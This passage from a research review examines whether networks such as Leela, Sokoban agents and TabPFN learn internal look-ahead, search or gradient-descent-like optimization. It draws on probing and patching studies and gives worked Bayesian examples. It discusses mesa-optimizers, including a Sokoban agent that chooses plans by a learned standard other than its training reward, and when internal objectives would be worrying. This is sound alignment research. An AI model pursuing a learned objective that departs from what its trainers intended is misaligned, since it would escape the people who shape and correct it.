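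Leela also solved longer mates slightly more often than shorter ones, whereas a search needs more computation as the mate gets deeper. The critic suggested that short problems tend to start with more surprising moves because their composers have fewer later moves in which to place something beautiful.

Erik Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move without seeing why it wins, perhaps simply because the move looks natural. His team had tried to avoid such cases by removing the puzzles that the weaker network solved. This is a fair defence of the original finding, but it limits the finding's scope. Jenner agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of the network's parameters probably store patterns and knowledge. The critic accepted that the results would also fit a mixture of pattern recognition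 and occasional look-ahead.

Depth and difficulty are related differently in puzzles from real games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) measured how often BT4 solved forced mates on Lichess without search.

| Forced mate in | Solved by BT4 |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

To solve a puzzle, the network had to choose a move that kept the forced mate at every step, so longer puzzles gave it more chances to go wrong. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that, after a correct first move, a mate in five is as difficult as a typical mate in four. On that assumption, BT4 finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two. Deeper mates therefore do seem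 harder for BT4 in positions from ordinary play. A limited search would explain the decline, but so would a stock of patterns with fewer long combinations than short ones.

The critic also proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly, because the rules for moving pieces stay the same and only the opponent's aim changes. Patterns based on a resisting opponent would be much less useful. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but thought this would mostly reflect pattern recognition, so the experiment might not settle the question.

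The disagreement is partly about words. A pattern that represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one counts as look-ahead in the sense used so far. The remaining dispute is whether Leela has a general procedure that it can apply to unfamiliar positions. Cruz concludes that the available methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then overrides

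Leela may play a different move even when its look-ahead finds the right one. Sandmann and colleagues discovered this by working out which move the network would play if each layer in turn were the last to contribute. In a tournament between these truncated versions, the rating rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11, then climbed to 2,268 over the last three layers. The head that carries information back from the third move is in layer 12, where the steep rise begins, although much else changes in the late layers too.

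The truncated versions often solved puzzles that the full network got wrong. Using the same kind of filter as Jenner's team, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the full network preferred another. To make sure that the full network could handle the rest of the line, they required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the position arose. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

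The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests on these failures. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and a probe predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the single attention weight between the third and first moves again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network therefore still looked ahead on these puzzles, but something in the later layers outweighed the result.

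The researchers measured how each layer's preferred moves affected features of the position such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured safe ones. The researchers then added a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations so that the opponent's threats would influence its moves less. They calculated these numbers from ordinary positions, not the puzzles. With this change in one late layer, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

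This supports the idea that a preference for safety caused many of the failures, but the figure should be read with caution because steering makes the network more aggressive in general, and puzzles tend to reward aggression. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover solutions the network had already found.

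Leela learned to imitate a search rather than to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues checked whether this training target could explain the failures. They ran the search used in training on each of the 8,648 positions, and on average 93.1% of the visits went to the right move. A network that reproduced the search faithfully would therefore have played that move. The researchers think that such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

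Look-ahead is thus one of several influences on Leela's output. A researcher who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determined the network's move would have predicted the wrong move in all of these puzzles.

### Planning without a search to copy

In Sokoban, a single player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play this game using only rewards, with no model of the rules and no search to imitate. The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory and can run its layers several times before each move. It rivalled agents with built-in planning, and it improved when it had more time to compute before acting. This suggested that the network was planning, but learned rules of thumb might have produced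 the same behaviour.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such an agent. They trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. When they drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate as the network kept computing.

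They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the required move to the activations on the first square of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they added random directions of similar size. In levels where the choice was between routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on the representations that the probes had found.

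Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The plans became readable at about the stage when the agent began to benefit from extra time. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of individual cases. In one, the agent formed a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked.

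Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Most channels store parts of a plan. In a channel for moves to the right, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

A plan begins with high numbers next to the boxes and targets. The network then applies the same small set of weights to every square, which extends each route by a square or so at a time. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Some weights continue a route in a straight line and others make it turn. At an obstacle, the numbers become negative, and the same weights pass the negative values back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps, so a different route can grow in their place.

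Sometimes the agent could push a box to its target by two routes. If the target is below the box and to its right, for example, the agent could push the box down first or right first. Both routes appear at first, but the channels for the two directions suppress each other on the box's square, and a small initial advantage grows until only one route remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

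The researchers also tested how much the agent depends on these channels by erasing the information the channels carry from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 channels that store plans reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share of levels solved by 41.3%.

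This mechanism fits the definition of internal search better than anything found in Leela, because the network generates alternative routes, marks some as blocked and selects among the rest. There is also some evidence that the procedure is general. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. There is good evidence that the mechanism is typical of such agents, since the researchers found the same components in four other independently trained networks.

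The agent chose routes by a cruder standard than its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, which favours short routes, but the numbers in the channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it selects plans by a standard it learned in training. They also call the difference from the reward benign, and the agent was still trying to solve the level.

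### Did copying a search produce the look-ahead?

The Sokoban agents show that a network can learn an internal search without imitating one. Leela might likewise have learned to look ahead because good moves in chess often depend on later moves. Alternatively, copying a search may have helped, because visit counts cover every alternative move, and training a network to reproduce them might make it more likely to represent several lines.

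Comparing Leela with the Sokoban agents can't separate these explanations. The DRC has a memory and runs its layers repeatedly, while Leela makes a single pass through 15 layers. Sokoban has no opponent, and most of its levels reward long-term planning, whereas many chess positions have a natural good move. Any of these differences could affect what a network learns.

A fair test would be to train two networks with the same architecture on the same chess positions, one on visit counts and the other only on game results, and then repeat the patching, attention and probing experiments on both. None of these studies made that comparison. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations would not be a suitable control, because those evaluations also come from a search.

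*Chessformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players, has features that respond to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others. These features aren't evidence of look-ahead, because a network can recognize a fork from the current board. Human players do look ahead, though, so a network trained on their moves still learns from the results of a kind of search.

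Miłosz and colleagues changed the training signal of BT4, a search-trained network, by training it further on games against itself in which neither side used search. The new signal depended on the results of the games and on the network's own forecasts of them. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on mates in four had risen from 77% to about 81%. Most of the room for improvement was in near misses, since the right move was the original network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. The further training recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability of less than about 5%.

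This suggests that the new signal mainly changed the ranking of moves that imitation had already made plausible. But the researchers didn't test for look-ahead inside the network before and after this training. The network also began with everything it had learned from search, so the experiment can't show what would have developed without a search to copy.

Evidence from puzzles also calls for caution. The researchers trained another copy of BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by about 258 Elo points. A comparison between kinds of training would therefore need to test ordinary positions too, because a network could look ahead more in puzzles without playing better chess. If a network trained only on game results depended on later moves as much as Leela does, the demands of chess would be enough to explain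 Leela's look-ahead. If it depended on them clearly less, imitation of search would be part of the explanation, and the finding would be less relevant to inference networks, which usually have no search to imitate.

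## What has been found inside networks trained for Bayesian inference?

Researchers have used probes and patching to examine inference networks, as they did with chess networks. Much of this work concerns TabPFN, a family of prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) that predict one column of a table from the others. So far, researchers have found weighted averages, running tallies of evidence and procedures that resemble fitting a line, but no search.

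### A frequency that nobody supplied

Suppose a network sees 250 points on a wavy line and has to predict the line's height elsewhere. The faster the line oscillates, the closer a point must be to help with the prediction. A good prediction therefore depends on the line's frequency, even though frequency does not appear in the training loss.

Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, looked for this frequency in seven PFNs. Four were tabular models that other groups released, and two were trained on smooth, wavy functions. The seventh was trained only on decision trees, whose outputs jump between constant values rather than forming waves. A linear probe recovered the frequency of sine waves from every network, with an R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

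For the network trained on decision trees, R² was 0.95, compared with 0.09 for the same architecture with random weights. In one of the networks trained on wavy functions, random weights reduced the linear probe's R² from 0.998 to 0.18, but a more flexible probe still reached 0.99. The information is present even in an untrained network, and training makes it recoverable with a simple weighted sum.

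The researchers tested whether the networks use the frequency by replacing the activations for one wave with those for another. In one PFN, doing this at any layer after the first changed the forecast almost completely to the other wave's. In the network trained on decision trees, they replaced only the 16 of 192 directions that correlated most strongly with frequency. This closed 68% of the gap between the two forecasts, measured in squared error, while replacing 16 random directions closed 6%.

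Real datasets have no known frequency to look for, so for these the researchers chose the directions in which TabPFN's activations varied most. In seven of eight pairs of datasets, replacing 64 of the 192 directions had at least 85% of the effect of replacing all of them. This shows which directions carry information about the dataset, but not what that information is.

### Forecasting by similarity

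Frequency determines how quickly the similarity between two points should fall with distance. Statisticians call a function that assigns such similarities a kernel. In kernel smoothing, they use it to forecast a value as a weighted average of known values.

Suppose a thermometer showed 22° at 1 pm, 21° at 2 pm and 19° at 5 pm, and we want to estimate the temperature at 4 pm. If a reading's weight halves with every hour of distance, the three weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the estimate is

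$$\frac{\tfrac18\cdot 22+\tfrac14\cdot 21+\tfrac12\cdot 19}{\tfrac18+\tfrac14+\tfrac12}=20$$

If temperatures changed faster, the weights should fall faster. Halving them every half hour gives 19.5°, which is closer to the 5 pm reading. The method also works for labels. If it was dry at 1 pm and 2 pm and raining at 5 pm, the original weights give rain at 4 pm a probability of 0.5/0.875, or 57%. The calculation never generates several answers and picks the best.

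Kernel smoothing only approximates Bayes' rule, but the exact calculation can be almost as simple. A Gaussian process is a prior over curves in which the kernel gives the correlation between the values at any two points. With the same kernel, exact readings and a prior average of 20°, the posterior mean at 4 pm is

$$20+\tfrac{4}{21}(21-20)+\tfrac{10}{21}(19-20)\approx 19.7$$

The 1 pm reading gets zero weight because, with this kernel, it adds no information beyond the 2 pm reading. The weights come from solving linear equations, so this posterior requires no search either.

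Sharma and colleagues trained a decoder that converts a PFN's activations into an explicit kernel. Gaussian processes using these kernels forecast about as accurately as two methods that fit a kernel to each dataset, in about a two-hundredth of the time. When the researchers gave the decoder activations from a PFN with random weights, its error in reconstructing one common type of kernel rose from 0.006 to 0.519. However, a similar decoder trained on the raw data did as well as the original decoder did with the trained PFN's activations. The activations therefore preserve enough information to specify a kernel, but these results don't show that the PFN uses one to compute its forecasts.

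*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of forecasting by similarity. It examines three tabular networks on 49 classification datasets. In one of them, TabPFN v2, attention at layer 9 concentrates on a few of the labeled rows the network has been given. The researchers used the attention weights to take a weighted vote over those labels, as in the rain example. The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the network's, and the vote classified 80% of new rows correctly, compared with 85% for the full network.

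They then forced layer 9 to give every row equal attention. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common label, so the network depends on these weights. The similarity behind them is learned, since a vote among the nearest rows in the network's final representation did much worse.

A different rule fits TabICLv2, another of the three networks. The rule averages the network's representations of the rows with each label, then gives a new row the label with the nearest average. It was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the network itself and 47% for the attention vote. Networks with almost the same accuracy can therefore work quite differently. The nearest-average rule compares candidates, but these are the few labels in the table, and the rule scores them by the new row's distance to averages of known examples.

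Biloš and colleagues caution that these rules describe the networks' behaviour, not their internal computation. But the rules do predict weaknesses. For example, changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention makes TabPFN's predictions worse, as one would expect of a vote.

The networks' learned similarities are also a compromise over many kinds of data, so a Gaussian process is more accurate when its fixed kernel happens to suit the function. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes. On a standard test function with ten inputs, 100 data points and little noise, the typical error was 1% of the function's standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 51% for TabPFN. On another ten-input function with 400 points, TabPFN did better, with an error of 11% against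 the Gaussian process's 34%.

### Layers that repeat a calculation

A network could still use its depth to search, so it matters what each layer adds. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six tabular networks on 49 tasks with two possible labels. They trained a separate decoder for each layer to measure how well the network could predict at that point. The decoders could make good predictions from early layers in all six networks. Skipping an early layer usually hurt predictions most, while skipping a middle or late one often had little effect.

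Some of this robustness comes from later layers repairing the damage. Skipping a middle layer of TabPFN v2 lowered the quality of the intermediate predictions, which then recovered over the following layers. This would happen if several layers made similar improvements to the same prediction.

Balef and colleagues tested this idea by training a small network that ran a single layer six times. It performed almost as well as a network with six different layers, despite having only 20% as many parameters, and clearly better than a single layer run once. The task therefore requires repeated computation, but each step can use the same layer. In *ElTab* (2026), another looped network's score on one dataset rose from 0.991 after one pass to 0.998 after six, compared with 0.997 for TabPFN. On most of the other datasets, the network improved little after the first few passes.

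A network that repeats its layers may be searching, as the Sokoban network described earlier does when it extends and revises routes. But it may instead be refining a set of similarities or improving the fit of a line. These experiments measured the quality of predictions at each step, which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for intermediate results instead. They ran TabPFN v2 on data that followed the formula $z = a\cdot b + c$ and found that a linear probe could read the product $a\cdot b$ from the middle layers. They took this as evidence that the network first multiplies and then adds, as a person would.

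A simpler explanation is that the product equals $z - c$, so a linear probe can read it from any activations that encode both the answer $z$ and the input $c$ linearly. Another probe could read the answer by layer 5, while the product became clearly readable only at layer 6. Gupta and colleagues didn't use patching to test whether the network needs the product. Their results show that TabPFN forms its answer well before the last layer, but not that it works through the formula in steps.

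### Fitting a line in a forward pass

The repeated step could be a step of gradient descent, the method used to train networks. Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) proposed that a transformer can use this method to fit a model to the examples in its input. This would happen in the activations during a single forward pass, while the weights stay fixed.

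Suppose the input contains two examples, $x=1$ with $y=2$ and $x=2$ with $y=4$, and the network has to predict $y$ for $x=3$. The hypotheses are lines $y=wx$, with some noise added. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the prior for $w$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean of $w$ is the value that minimizes

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)^2+\tfrac12 w^2$$

Statisticians call this method ridge regression, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes gradient descent as a way to approximate its solution with limited computation. Here the slope of $L$ is $6w-10$, which is zero at the posterior mean of 10/6, or about 1.67. Starting at $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves $w$ to 1.0, then 1.4, then 1.56, approaching 1.67. The corresponding forecasts for $x=3$ are 3.0, 4.2 and 4.7, approaching the correct posterior predictive mean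 of 5.0.

The first of these steps can be rewritten as an attention layer. With a step size of $\eta$ and a new input $x_*$, the forecast after one step from zero is

$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x_*)$$

This adds up the known values of $y$, weighting each by the product of its $x$ and the new $x$. The product acts as a measure of similarity, so one step of gradient descent is related to kernel smoothing. Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers, computes this kind of sum. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks made only of linear attention layers and showed that the learned weights matched the construction. A stack of layers can carry out several steps of gradient descent.

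*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, however, the best step is preconditioned, meaning it uses a different step size for each direction. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a proof of this by Ahn and colleagues. In the example above, one step of size 1/6 would reach the posterior mean, and a layer trained on many similar datasets can learn a step size that suits the typical dataset.

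*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) describes deep networks in which most layers prepare the data so that a single gradient step at the end, rather than many small ones, gives nearly the best fit. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that transformers with ordinary attention may classify examples by gradient descent with a kernel, which would connect this research to the votes in TabPFN.

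It is uncertain how far these findings apply to large networks. Von Oswald and colleagues expected theirs to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from examples. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) note in *Iterative Amortized Inference* that such results depend on particular assumptions and that it remains unclear how they generalize.

Some evidence also suggests that transformers do not closely match the classical methods. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which researchers altered the examples to mislead a transformer. The same alterations often failed to mislead classical algorithms, or even a second transformer trained from a different random start.

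### Tests against known posteriors

The exact posterior for a realistic dataset is usually unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a network follows Bayes' rule or a good substitute. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tasks for which they could calculate the exact posterior. In one, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. After seeing 17 pairs, the network should give each of the three remaining outputs a probability of one third for any input it hasn't seen.

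There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible rules, far too many to memorize. The uncertainty of a small transformer's forecasts was off by an average of 0.003 bits. For comparison, the uncertainty among three equally likely options is 1.58 bits. In deeper layers, the transformer's attention narrowed to the symbols that were still possible.

Although Agarwal and colleagues call this hypothesis elimination, which sounds like search, the network can cross symbols off a list without representing any complete rule, because the correct forecast depends only on which outputs it has already seen. An LSTM, an older type of network that compresses its input into a fixed-size memory, did nearly as well, with an error of 0.009 bits.

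Removing any one layer of the transformer raised its error more than tenfold, whereas many layers of the tabular networks seemed dispensable. Different measurements may explain part of this difference. Balef and colleagues mainly measured how well a network ranked examples, and a ranking can stay the same when the probabilities change. Agarwal and colleagues measured deviations of a few thousandths of a bit.

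A second task required the network to track something that changes. Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty and has a 10% chance of switching before each part. It produces bad parts 10% of the time when sound and 50% of the time when faulty. If the probability of a fault was 20% after the last part, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, when the machine makes the next one. If that part is bad, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.13/(0.13 + 0.074), or 64%. The probabilities of the two states, updated after each part, are called a belief state.

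Agarwal and colleagues used processes with five hidden states and new probabilities for every sequence. On sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, the transformer's average error was less than 0.0001 bits. On sequences of 50, the error was only 0.03 bits, which suggests that the network had learned an update it could keep applying. In Mamba, a network without attention, the final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

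Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, found belief states inside a transformer. The process they studied has three hidden states, so each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle. These points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained the transformer only to predict the next symbol, but a linear projection of its activations reproduced the fractal. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) looks for similar structures in large language models.

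A belief state contains information about the future because it determines the probability of every later observation. If a network predicted the part after next by first representing the machine's next state, it would be looking ahead in the sense used for chess. But it would have nothing to choose, because the machine changes state regardless of the prediction.

The known posteriors also show where training fails. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested whether networks could infer what type of rule had produced the data. With 16 numbers arranged in a circle, the rule either shifts every number by the same amount or pairs the numbers arbitrarily. The two types start out equally likely. If two pairs fit the same shift, the probability of a shift rises to 94%, because once the first pair is known, a shift makes the second certain, while an arbitrary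 rule gives it a 1 in 15 chance. A third matching pair raises the probability to 99.5%.

A small transformer learned this with an average error of 0.12 bits, and a larger one had an error of 0.005 bits. When the researchers gave the numbers new names in every sequence and supplied a key, the error was 1.28 bits, and it was still 1.17 bits for a network with 316 million parameters.

Networks also failed to recognize rules of the form $y=ax+b$ in arithmetic that wraps around at 17. The error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. A program could recognize these rules by trying all 272 combinations of $a$ and $b$, or by solving for them from two $(x, y)$ pairs, but training produced neither method. Other training might, since Dalal and colleagues didn't try introducing harder cases gradually, which had helped networks learn shifts.

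### Optimization without a plan

Gradient descent inside a network is optimization, because the network holds a value such as $w$ in its activations and changes it to reduce an error. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore connected their findings with the mesa-optimizers of Hubinger and colleagues, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* calls the internal error a mesa-objective.

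However, the network improves a description of data it has already received. In the example, $w$ is the slope of a line, and $L(w)$ depends only on the prior and two recorded points. Changing $w$ doesn't change those points, and no variable represents something the network might do later. In Sokoban, by contrast, the internal variables represent future pushes, which the agent then makes.

Gradient descent also differs from internal search as defined earlier, because it adjusts one candidate without comparing it to others. A network could, however, run gradient descent from several starting points and keep the best result. For a single attention layer, calling the computation "optimization" is partly a choice of description, because the same sum is both a gradient step and a similarity-weighted total. Finding such a step in an inference network is therefore not evidence that the network plans.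 An internal objective would be more worrying if it depended on what happens after the network gives its answer, but none of these studies reports an objective of that kind.

### What the studies could have missed

Most of the tasks were small or smooth, so they needed little search. Sharma and colleagues mainly tested single waves and other regular functions. When they mixed two waves, a linear probe for both frequencies and both strengths reached an R² of only 0.50 in one network. They say they found where the network stores frequency and that the network uses this information, but they did not find how attention computes it.

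The simple rules also do not fully explain the networks' behaviour. The correlation of 0.89 between TabPFN's probabilities and the attention vote leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained. The average correlation fell from 0.93 on tasks with two labels to 0.80 on tasks with ten, so something other than a vote could matter most on the harder tasks. Biloš and colleagues think later layers account for what the vote does not explain.

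Probes are also most informative about quantities that networks represent well. Pickens and colleagues could use a linear probe to read each unknown's posterior mean from TabPFN's activations, with more accuracy in later layers. The problems mentioned earlier were with how the unknowns vary together, where an inference method might have to consider combinations of hypotheses. These harder posteriors would be a better place to look for evidence of search.

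None of these studies set out to find search. Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. A comparable study of an inference network would select datasets on which kernel smoothing and small networks fail but the full network succeeds. It would then use datasets with two rival explanations to test whether the network represents the one it rejects, and whether disturbing that representation changes the answer. Without such a study, the lack of reported search is only weak evidence that inference networks don't search.

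## When would an inference network have reason to search or plan?

Training favours a search inside a network if the search lowers the loss and fits in the available layers. Leela's look-ahead shows that a single forward pass can do some of this computation. Whether an inference network would learn it too depends on how often looking ahead would improve its probabilities, which varies greatly between tasks.

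### What inference tasks share with games

The rules of chess are the same in every game, so a network can store them in its weights and apply them to positions it has never seen. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights the Sokoban agent uses to extend routes encode how each push moves a box, which makes them part of a learned model of the game. In inference, the network usually has the data and must infer the rule behind them, so a PFN given a new table has no fixed rules for simulating it. Other inference tasks do have fixed rules, such as a grammar for checking whether a sentence structure is possible.

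Chess also has long forced lines. A check leaves the opponent few replies, so a network can follow one line for several moves without considering many branches. Similarly, one choice in a logic puzzle can force a series of others. A noisy measurement only makes some hypotheses less probable, without forcing any conclusion.

Many chess moves also depend on a later step, as the knight sacrifice on g6 depends on the rook move to h4. The counterpart in inference is an assumption that looks plausible until its consequences contradict the evidence.

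Finally, a network needs enough layers to search or plan, because each step that uses an earlier result has to come after the step that produced it. The Sokoban agent has nine layers of sequential computation per move, and its success rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first position ten times before acting. Most inference networks answer each query in one pass, so a network with 12 layers can't carry out 50 dependent steps unless it finds a shortcut.

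| Feature | Chess and Sokoban | Smooth posterior | Hard-to-find explanation | Data from agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules to simulate | Yes | Rarely | Often, for checking a candidate | For the surroundings, but aims vary |
| Long forced lines | Often | No | Often | If the agent has few good options |
| Answer hinges on a later step | Often | No | Yes, if a contradiction appears late | Yes, if the agent plans ahead |
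| Enough layers | For short lines | Yes, few steps needed | For small problems | For short plans |

### Smooth posteriors

A posterior is smooth if similar hypotheses have similar probabilities and lead to similar forecasts, as they do for the coin with an unknown bias. After seven heads in ten tosses, the most probable bias is 70%, while averaging over all possible biases gives a 66.7% chance of heads on the next toss. Even a perfect search for the most probable bias would not improve the forecast here, because a network that used that bias would have an average loss about 0.003 higher than one that used the average.

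Most of the tasks in the PFN studies were of this kind. But some posteriors over ordinary curves have separate peaks. Suppose a sensor takes a reading once an hour. Waves with periods of three hours and an hour and a half can produce identical readings, while a wave with a period of two hours fits those readings badly. The network then needs to represent both peaks. It still wouldn't have to try periods one at a time, because a layer can compare the data with dozens of them at once.

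### Explanations that are hard to find

Search becomes useful when only a few hypotheses fit the evidence and they aren't obvious, as in Sudoku. Suppose a simulator picks one of the roughly $6.7\times10^{21}$ completed grids at random and hides most of its numbers, and a network learns to give the probability of each digit in each empty cell. Usually only one grid fits the remaining numbers, so each correct probability is 0 or 1.

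The numbers already in a Sudoku cell's row, column and box may rule out everything except 4 and 7. A network that stops there gives each digit 50% and has a loss of 0.69. It could do better by trying the 4. Perhaps a 4 forces a 9 in another cell, which forces a 2 somewhere else, until the same number appears twice in one row. The answer must then be 7, and the loss falls to zero. This would be internal search that selects a candidate by its consistency with the clues.

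Training favours such a search more strongly the more often it is needed. If one question in 100 requires the test, learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.007. Ruling out the digits already in the row, column and box can reduce the loss on a single question from 2.20, for nine equally likely digits, to 0.69. Training would therefore tend to produce this simple rule first, and the search only when little else could lower the loss.

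A search for explanations also has to continue after it finds one that fits, whereas a search for a winning move could stop at the first one it finds. Suppose three grids fit the clues, and two of them have a 7 in the cell. The correct probability of a 7 is then 67%, and reporting it gives an average loss of 0.64. If a network stopped after finding one grid with a 7 and reported 95%, its average loss would be 1.03.

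However, a huge set of hypotheses doesn't always require a search. There are about 1.8 billion ways to group the words of a 20-word sentence into nested pairs, and a grammar may allow only a few of them. But if the probability of a phrase doesn't depend on the words around it, a parser can calculate the probabilities of short phrases once and reuse them in longer ones. It only has to consider 1,330 ways of splitting a phrase in two to get the exact total probability of all 1.8 billion groupings. A network could learn this procedure, working from short phrases to long ones, without proposing and testing complete structures.

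This shortcut rarely works for computer programs, because changing one instruction can change the effect of everything after it. To infer a program from its inputs and outputs, a network would often have to propose a program and work out what it does. It might instead recognize a familiar kind of problem, as a chess player recognizes a familiar attack.

Training may also fail to produce a useful search, as it did with the arithmetic rules that Dalal and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that a network that can propose rules but not check them may give no better probabilities than one that can do neither, so small weight changes toward a full search would not lower the training loss.

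Designers can also put the search outside the network, as the Scientist AI design does by splitting the work between an Explainer and a Predictor. This suits explanations that are hard to find but easy to check. If it works, the Predictor has less need to search within a single pass, and people can read the candidate explanations. No experiments have tested the design yet, so nobody knows how much the Predictor would still learn to search internally.

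### Data produced by agents

Planning can also enter inference through the data, because evidence often consists of what somebody did. Suppose a woman at a junction is on her way to either a café or a library, and the two are equally likely. She would turn left with probability 0.9 if she were going to the café and 0.2 if she were going to the library. She turns left. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{café}\mid\text{left})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}\approx 0.82$$

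The calculation is as short as the one for the sore throat, but the likelihoods are harder to obtain. A laboratory can measure how often a test comes out positive, but knowing how often someone with a given goal would turn left at this junction requires working out which way reaches that goal faster.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals in this way. Their model first plans a route to each possible goal and then uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the observed steps to the goal. It assumes that people usually, but not always, take the best route. With two possible turns, the probability of going left is

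$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{goal})=\frac{e^{-\beta C_{\text{left}}}}{e^{-\beta C_{\text{left}}}+e^{-\beta C_{\text{right}}}}$$

where $C$ is the cost of reaching the goal after each turn and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. In their mazes, a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs about 1.4. The figures in the example follow if $\beta$ is 1, turning left makes the way to the café 2.2 steps shorter, and turning left makes the way to the library 1.4 steps longer.

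Suppose a new wall makes the left turn 1.4 steps longer for the café as well. The woman would then turn left with probability 0.2 whichever goal she had, so seeing her turn left would leave the probability that she is going to the café at 50%. A network that had memorized 0.9 and 0.2 would still output 82%. To be right in mazes it has never seen, a network needs a way to compare routes. It could spread distances outward from each goal, one square at a time, much as the Sokoban agent extends its routes.

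The same calculation predicts what the woman will do next. Suppose that at the next junction, someone going to the café would turn right 80% of the time and someone going to the library 30% of the time. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two goals gives a 71% chance that she turns right. To predict this one turn, the network would have planned a route to each destination.

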